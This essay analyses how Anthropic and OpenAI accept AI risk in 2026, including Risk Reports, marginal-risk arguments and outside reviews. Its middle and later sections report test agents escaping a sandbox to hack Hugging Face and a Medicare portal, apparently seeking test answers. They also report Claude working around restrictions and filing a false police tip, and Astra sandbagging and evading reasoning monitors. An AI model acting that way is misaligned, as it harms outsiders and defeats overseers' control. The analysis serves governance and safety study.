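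| Change to the policy itself | The board, after consulting the Trust | Not required |

A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the individual reviewers or their superiors. They also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers may publish their disagreements as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

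The reviewers have no veto, however. They receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their criticism may arrive after the executives have already approved the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust see the report. The two bodies could then act on the criticism, at least in cases where they have a vote.

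### Benefits that the company counts for itself

Under the policy, each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's work justify the risks, judged by the effects on the world at large rather than on the company's profits. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, the first under the current system, concluded that the company's development and release of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

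Anthropic described three kinds of benefit. It could put extra effort into valuable uses such as medical research, make safety practices cheap and practical enough for competitors to copy, and tell governments and the public about AI's dangers with more credibility than an outsider. Its examples included discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofits, research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks, and published methods for testing models. Anthropic believed it would lose much of this if it stopped building some of the world's most capable models.

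The head of billing in the earlier example could compare $500,000 with $200,000, but Anthropic gave no figure for either the benefits or the expected harm. It relied on its finding that all four risks were low, so fairly modest benefits would outweigh them. It also expected the argument about benefits to matter more "if and when risks rise", so the decision would depend more on the least measurable part of the report as the danger grew.

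Another problem is that the comparison leaves out how Anthropic's models may help rivals advance, and those rivals may have weaker safeguards. Rivals can copy the models, and Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry. Anthropic discussed this openly and said that faster progress might raise or lower the overall risk, but it treated the effect as a caveat. Yet it counted as a benefit the safety practices it hoped the same rivals would copy.

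Anthropic's staff make the whole assessment, and the company chooses the outside experts who comment on it. No step includes a hospital that might suffer an AI-assisted attack, or anyone else who represents third parties. The Zika panel wouldn't let benefits to society justify more than a near-zero risk to bystanders, but Anthropic's test has no such limit. Mowshowitz, who could see both sides of the argument in the August report, wrote of the company's favourable verdict, "Obviously they cannot be objective about this." An honest company could still reach the right answer, but if it reaches a wrong one, the people who would bear the risk have no way to correct it.

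### From a fixed promise to a comparison with rivals

Anthropic originally made a simpler promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised it as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version required a set of safeguards for each level of capability. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

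Anthropic still decided what risk was acceptable, but its standard was a full risk acceptance criterion because the company set it beforehand and it didn't depend on how other companies behaved. An engineer could have told the chief executive that the safeguards were missing and that the policy therefore required a pause.

In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the promise with two published lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second, more demanding list sets out what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it unilaterally.

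Anthropic's reason is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers were cautious, but one developer's caution achieves little. If Anthropic paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic would also lose its ability to study the most capable models and to influence the industry. The company acknowledged that this situation hadn't arisen yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

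This argument is serious because a pause that moved the lead to a more reckless company could leave third parties worse off, even though Anthropic had kept its word. The physicists on the Manhattan Project reasoned similarly about the German bomb, but they kept going after Germany surrendered. It therefore matters whether anyone checks that the race is still as Anthropic describes it. A new Risk Report every few months gives Anthropic a regular occasion to check.

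In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Flexibility is useful when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing is hard. Anthropic says it dropped the promise because of competitive pressure, which is also what would have made the promise hard to keep. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

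Anthropic had adjusted its rules before, in smaller ways. The policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses from the first year, including a set of evaluations finished three days after a three-month deadline. The lapse was trivial, and Anthropic reasonably explained that staff had used the extra days to test the models better. But the next version of the policy extended the deadline to six months, whereas a rocket company that misses one of the FAA's limits can't change the limit.

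Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. If it is about to build a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their precautions. Neither promise applies if even one competitor with such a model can't make the argument, and Anthropic warns that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell.

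### If every developer makes the marginal argument

Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and a group of terrorists would use any one of them to attempt a biological attack. Access to a model raises the group's chance of success from zero to 1%. If one developer withdraws its model, the terrorists use another, so the risk stays at 1%. Each developer can truthfully say that its own marginal risk is zero. The five marginal risks add up to zero, but the total risk is 1%, and it would disappear if all five developers withdrew their models.

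No developer in this example has miscalculated. Each takes the other four models as given, which is why Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But the five developers together could avoid those risks. Adrian Kent objected that the danger from asteroids, which nobody can prevent, doesn't justify adding a danger that somebody can prevent. In the marginal-risk argument, each company treats the other companies' avoidable dangers as if they were as unavoidable as asteroids.

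The argument is much weaker for loss of control. Suppose each of the five models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 4.9%, and if one developer stops, it falls to about 3.9%. That developer's marginal risk is almost the full 1%, and it would change little if its rivals were somewhat more careless. To justify continuing on grounds of risk alone, the developer would have to show that stopping would make the others more dangerous. In this example, the risk from each of the other four would have to rise from 1% to about 1.25% to cancel out the reduction. That could happen if the most careful company stopped, but the claim needs evidence, and the company that wants to continue would be the one producing it.

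Minnesota's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co.* (1920). A fire that the railway had allegedly started merged with another and burned the plaintiff's property. The railway argued that it shouldn't be liable if the other fire would have done the damage anyway. The court disagreed, because otherwise everyone who started a fire could avoid liability by pointing to another fire. It held that the railway was liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage. A court might treat AI developers similarly, but only after the harm had happened, and only if the victims could trace it to a developer.

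Anthropic has put some limits on its own use of the argument that its marginal contribution to risk is small. If it decides that the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on this argument, it must publish a comparison with competitors, describe the benefits of continuing, and say what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. For the February report, it defined absolute risk as the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This definition is a good test of whether Anthropic's conduct could serve as a general rule, but it doesn't measure the total risk from developers as they are.

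None of these steps makes anyone responsible for the combined risk from all five developers in the example. The board and the Trust can decide whether Anthropic should continue, but they have no authority over the other four, whose own boards may be hearing the same argument. Anthropic says third parties should oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate, ideally through national regulation coordinated between countries. This implies that Anthropic considers its current procedure a second-best substitute for public authorisation.

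### The August report and the factor of two

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document covering the period to 15 July, on 14 August 2026. Two of the four risk ratings had worsened since February, though none was above "low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One of them changed after a mistake with Anthropic's bioweapon filters. The filters were off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz puts the number of people involved at roughly 50,000.

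The signers had therefore approved the February rating without knowing about the gap. The regular reports worked as intended here, because Anthropic found the mistake, published it and corrected the rating. He praises the company for disclosing this and other failures that it could have kept quiet, but he doubts its confidence that it would notice a dangerous model. Anthropic did not notice that its models had reached real websites during tests until similar events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records.

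The report's treatment of automated research led to a longer dispute. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects two years of AI progress at the old rate to happen in one year, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. For example, if AI development normally became nine times more effective in a year, it would have to become 81 times (nine times nine) more effective in a year.

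METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, had already criticised the February report on this subject. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

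In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

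METR had access to the private version and other internal data. The benchmark figures below come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests of AI ability. They compare the rate of progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| A leading indicator in the private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
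| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark scores including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already passed the threshold, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes separately about the finding, as saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

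The public wording wasn't false, and a company may reasonably report its best estimate. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either METR's or Anthropic's figures, and it can determine whether a heavily redacted report needs outside review. Review is compulsory if the signers conclude that the model is past the threshold. Otherwise, it's optional unless the Trust asks for it. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust hadn't asked for a review of the August report.

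Anthropic had also revised the threshold in July, a month before the report. Under the new wording, AI could speed up research dramatically without meeting the threshold if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic said it wanted to detect a self-reinforcing process but had found this hard to define. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose all such changes, so the people who apply the criterion also draft it. Mowshowitz expects frontier developers to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

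But on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This should make outside review compulsory for the next heavily redacted report, although the wording leaves some doubt about whether any existing model counts.

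Meeting the threshold doesn't require a pause. Anthropic's plan is to do ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical work on its models, test their behaviour systematically and publish the results with outside review. Its recommendations for the industry are much stricter. Developers should be able to show that neither a top-tier state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. But Mowshowitz points out that in August Anthropic still treated attacks by nation states as outside the scope of its security measures.

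### Who signed what

Under the policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve the August report. It rated all four risks as low, so marginal risk probably didn't play a major role. If it didn't, the board and the Trust only had to receive the report.

The November statement was in a registration statement for a share offering. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a majority of the company's directors must sign that document, and investors can sue them if it contains a materially false statement. The law therefore requires more signatures on what Anthropic tells its investors about the threshold than the policy requires on the Risk Report itself, and it exposes the signers to more personal liability. A third party harmed by a model would have no similar claim against the executives for approving a mistaken Risk Report.

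Anthropic did not need METR's approval. METR's staff gave an independent opinion, which is worth more than the company's own view of its work, but Anthropic could have ignored it. Anthropic declared the threshold met within days, which suggests that outside criticism can influence the company, although Anthropic may have been moving towards that conclusion anyway.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

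Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither sought nor received access to try the unreleased models.

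The terms were looser than those for an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, using only the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But readers can rely on such a review only if they trust the company not to use its veto, and a company that did use it might never have to explain why.

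For the research on acceleration, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

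Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and by then its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. If the details would help a careless rival, publishing them could increase the danger to everyone. It would also reduce Anthropic's lead, so the company's commercial interest and the public's safety are both reasons for secrecy here, and an outsider can't tell which one motivated a particular redaction. METR could judge some of the redactions because it saw the evidence. A public body that can keep secrets could also check them if it were shown the full evidence.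 Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena that evidence.

### The delayed training run

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also proposed federal legislation. He wrote that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted it. Anthropic would continue smaller-scale research. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

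The policy did not obviously require this. It allows Anthropic to take more precautions than it has promised, and the company did so, somewhat to its own disadvantage. That counts against the view that a commercial developer will always accept whatever risk its rules allow.

The delay may not have reduced the danger by much. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that estimate is right, it supports Anthropic's claim that one company can do little alone, but it is also a reason not to treat a voluntary delay as a replacement for the old promise. The universities in Cambridge needed the council's agreement to resume their riskier gene-splicing experiments, but Anthropic can resume training as soon as its own leaders are satisfied.

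### Who chooses the signers

A company's board normally appoints its chief executive, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, so the trustees could eventually replace directors who let the chief executive take excessive risks. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), an account of the company's October stock-market filing, reports that trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic's shares directly. This rule makes them more independent than the two executives who approve the Risk Reports.

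The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the shareholder vote on almost everything except the Trust's choice of directors. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. Amodei and McCandlish, whose approval every Risk Report needed in November 2026, are both co-founders and so also belonged to the group with the controlling vote.

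Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledge doesn't affect the vote, and it weakens the financial motive to take risks without removing it. For example, if a founder had a $10 billion stake and kept $2 billion of it, a long delay that halved the share price would cost the founder $1 billion and the causes due to receive the rest $4 billion. The people who make the final decision may own billions of dollars' worth of Anthropic, even though its policy disqualifies an outside reviewer with any financial interest in the company.

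The trustees come closest in this system to representing third parties. They can demand an outside review, choose who conducts it, and refuse to approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk. But the public doesn't elect them. When Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, it let the trustees choose their own successors. A trustee who approved a risk to third parties would answer to the other trustees, whereas NASA's head, who consents to risks on behalf of people living under a flight path, answers to an elected president.

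## OpenAI in 2026: test agents that reached outsiders, and the release of Astra

Two executives must approve Anthropic's Risk Reports. At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates can alone accept the residual risk of a new model. OpenAI wrote its approval rules mainly for releases, but in the summer of 2026, models it was still testing broke into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI took weeks to tell some of those organisations.

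### Who can say yes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangers. A model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, help them carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research so much that new risks appear faster than anyone can manage them. Each danger has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented one.

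Before a release, staff test the model and write a Capabilities Report. If the model has reached a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, reviews both. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones.

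The chief executive or his designee then decides, and the framework clearly makes that person responsible for "accepting any residual risks". But the same person appoints the Safety Advisory Group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. He can also decide without the group, which cannot delay a decision by withholding its advice. By contrast, NASA's technical authorities can block a manager, at least until someone more senior decides.

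The Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions, but the chief executive doesn't need approval from either beforehand.

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model. That is much vaguer than the FAA's limit of one casualty in 10,000 launches, and the people applying it decide what counts as sufficient. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said before April 2025 that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The current framework has no "medium" label.

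OpenAI may also weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with poorer ones. It must first confirm what the rival has done, conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer but still allows a large reduction. If the rival's safeguards stopped 20% of attacks and OpenAI's stopped 90%, OpenAI could lower its own figure to 21% and still meet the condition.

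### Two companies take responsibility

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. One section covers how to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Staff compare a model with a series of risk tiers and allow a margin for error. For example, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

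If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't release the model until it has added safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff write down why and describe foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning might fail. These conditions partly serve the purpose of the expiry date on a company's risk acceptance form, because a later reader can use them to judge when to reconsider.

The section on responsibility names two companies and no individual. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the EU code, so a regulator knows which company to pursue. For who approves a release, the document refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework, and so to the chief executive.

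The two frameworks cover only very large harms. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document has a lower threshold that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally that might escape its oversight.

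### Agents under test break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never intended to release. The prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities, and relied on an isolated environment without direct internet access to protect everyone else.

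The agents got out, apparently to look for the test answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on the two models took over parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI reported in its technical account of the breach that the agents ran programs on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained login credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also misused a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, and an account at another service that OpenAI did not name.

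OpenAI's staff had already seen several warnings. Around 26 May, one team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. More warnings followed, and after each one, somebody had to decide whether to continue.

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
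| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline and restricted how agents could use it |
| 7 July | The restrictions were in place | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 19 July | An alert showed more unexpected activity | Investigated and stopped the test |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running again |

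Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI realized that its own test agents were responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

This was fast compared with what followed. It also meant that Hugging Face, unlike the 400 shops in the billing example, knew who had harmed it. The two companies established this by comparing evidence, so Hugging Face's knowledge depended partly on the honesty of the company that had harmed it.

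Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepted that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have prompted an earlier response. It estimated that the monitoring it installed afterwards would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

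METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a separate 91-page analysis. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They could therefore investigate what the agents did, but not the decision on 27 June to let the test continue or the week OpenAI took to identify the victim.

### The Medicare portal

By then, another agent had broken into an Australian government website, and OpenAI didn't know. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get private data from a national health institute, then retrieved public and non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

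Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government gave parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched billions of old training and test runs for similar behaviour, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare case.

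OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

The direct harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. But the agency didn't know about the weakness in the portal for 83 days, and OpenAI had known about it for at least the last 29. During those 29 days, a criminal could have found and used the same weakness, because the only people able to repair it didn't know it was there.

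Part of the delay may have an innocent explanation, because a company searching billions of records has to check what it finds before it alarms a foreign government. But a portal's owner can start repairs before the investigation ends. By waiting, OpenAI let a known risk to an outsider continue, whether or not anyone there thought of this as accepting a risk.

Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reported that the unauthorised access extended beyond Medicare and that OpenAI had set up a local taskforce on the risk of AI cyberattacks.

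Other cases emerged during the autumn. In mid-September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported a first group, along with a new process for employees to report safety problems. Nine days later, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that agents had posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online. Those users had a contract with OpenAI, but other people in the images may not have.

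By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", although it found and disclosed them only months after they happened.

### Had anyone accepted the risk?

When agents first began behaving strangely in the spring, OpenAI had probably not noticed the danger to Hugging Face, so it had not knowingly accepted that risk. It had designed the isolated environment to balance security against usefulness, based on what it then understood about the threat.

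On 27 June, by contrast, on-call staff knew that agents were probing a network they weren't supposed to explore, and advised that the test could go on. This looks like risk acceptance, but without a form, an owner or an expiry date. The staff were probably thinking about OpenAI's network, since the alert concerned that, and may not have considered outsiders at all. The decision also didn't reach the people who were supposed to make such decisions. OpenAI says that even in early July, the significance of the agents' actions wasn't apparent to the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents.

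The formal rules probably would not have sent the question to the chief executive. The Preparedness Framework applies to deployments, including some agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and lets staff select a model for review during development if they expect it to be dangerous enough. It is unclear whether a test counts as a deployment under the framework. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for hacking, and the framework requires protection against a High model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI needed better protection than it had if the tests counted; otherwise, the rules did not cover the stage at which the models had the fewest safeguards.

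Rules of this kind also have a circular problem. The chief executive accepts the residual risk of a release after reading the test results, but the tests carry risk too. Somebody needs to accept that risk separately, and on weaker evidence, because nobody yet knows how capable the model is.

Medical researchers solve the same problem by seeking approval for the experiment itself. OpenAI's isolated environment served the same purpose as the clinic that confined the Zika volunteers. After agents escaped it more than once, OpenAI repaired the gaps it had found and started again within days. No outside body had to agree that the repairs were good enough.

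Even a rule that clearly covered testing might have missed these cases because the harm was too small. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and the damage to the Medicare portal was far below $1 billion. The people most likely to suffer from a test in 2026 were outsiders facing moderate losses, but the procedure that ends with a named person accepting residual risk is for catastrophes. OpenAI says its other safeguards deal with smaller harms.

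The Preparedness Framework anticipated part of what happened, warning that a model able to bypass isolation and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. The warning is true, but it describes the danger as a problem for OpenAI's oversight. An approval form that included the question "whose computers could this agent reach if it got out?" might have led somebody to consider Hugging Face.

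OpenAI's best defence is that these tests protect the public, because a developer has to measure how well its models can hack to know which safeguards they need. The benefit is real, and banning such tests would probably make releases more dangerous. But that benefit more easily justifies testing in a secure environment than continuing to test in one that agents have already escaped. Hugging Face bore the risk without being asked, and some of the benefit went to OpenAI, which needed the results to sell its next model.

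### False tips and other people's tests

Anthropic had the same gap. On 9 October, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during both tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

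In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through their website for unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

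Haiku is the smallest kind of Claude model, and newer versions had already overtaken this one, so a developer can't protect outsiders by watching only its most powerful models. Anthropic wouldn't have caught the problem through its Risk Reports either, because they cover four catastrophic dangers that don't include false tips. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a more cautious response than its description of the harm would suggest.

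Organisations that specialise in testing were involved in incidents too. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI later described incidents involving the security company Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face breach. The Institute is part of the British government, so putting a public body in charge of testing would not by itself keep agents away from outsiders. But it would mean that someone answerable to voters, at least those in Britain, had to explain to them what went wrong.

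At the end of September, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, a newsletter article based partly on reporting by Axios, that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Most may not have harmed anyone. But if only one in 1,000 of 30,000 episodes had affected an outsider, 30 people or organisations would have needed the developer to find the episode and tell them about it.

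### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

While investigating the breaches, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, a model better at hacking than any it had sold before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and said it would test the model with government agencies and selected safety organisations.

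On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. It had scored 100% on a public test of hacking ability, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious weaknesses that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two previously unknown weaknesses. Experts also watched it break into a well-defended browser and operating system.

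OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. It said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach, although a different model from the same family had regained control of an internal service on 19 July.

Astra's safeguards had to guard against both criminal use and misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities, and planned to extend access to people who defend computer systems. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, gave suspicious accounts less help, and added monitors that can stop an agent mid-task.

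| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful hacking requests designed to get round its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

These are large improvements, but neither result shows that the remaining risk is small. If each disguised request had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone who tried eight would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the model. This isn't an estimate of how often criminals succeed, because real attempts aren't independent and other safeguards might still stop someone who gets past the model, but it shows why OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone.

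The 0% result has a similar limit. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests and seen no break-in attempts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. A week after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its detailed account of the model's testing, to explain that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable everywhere. It also said readers should consider evidence that models can recognise when someone is testing them.

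OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed another weakness on the day of the release. Monitors partly rely on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote. Astra could do badly on a test without getting caught when OpenAI told it to, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found this mainly by instructing the model to evade the monitors, and its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules. Still, one of the main safeguards was less dependable for a model that could do more harm.

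### Who accepted the risk of Astra?

Neither of OpenAI's September announcements names the person who approved the release. *Path to Astra* says "we believe" the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or his designee decided whether to accept the remaining risk. A federal authorising official has to sign in her own name, so that anyone inside the agency can find out whom to question. A hospital manager reading OpenAI's announcement would learn a lot about the evidence but could only infer who had judged it good enough.

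The timing of the criterion is a bigger problem. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework described standards for High models but left the Critical standard for later, and OpenAI expected to revise it before any model reached that level. In August 2026, with Astra nearly ready, OpenAI was still promising in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further.

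OpenAI stopped some training on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued. It can reasonably argue that it satisfied the rule, because it worked out stronger safeguards before allowing each activity to resume. But it was deciding what a Critical model required in the same weeks that it was deciding whether Astra met those requirements. A risk acceptance criterion protects outsiders partly because people set it before they know what they would have to give up to meet it. By August, a stricter standard would have delayed a finished product.

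Outsiders had little time to object. OpenAI warned about Astra's abilities almost four weeks before the release, but it published its evidence and its conclusion that the safeguards were adequate only two days before. By contrast, Cambridge's residents had seven months to study gene splicing, and the work that worried them stopped in the meantime.

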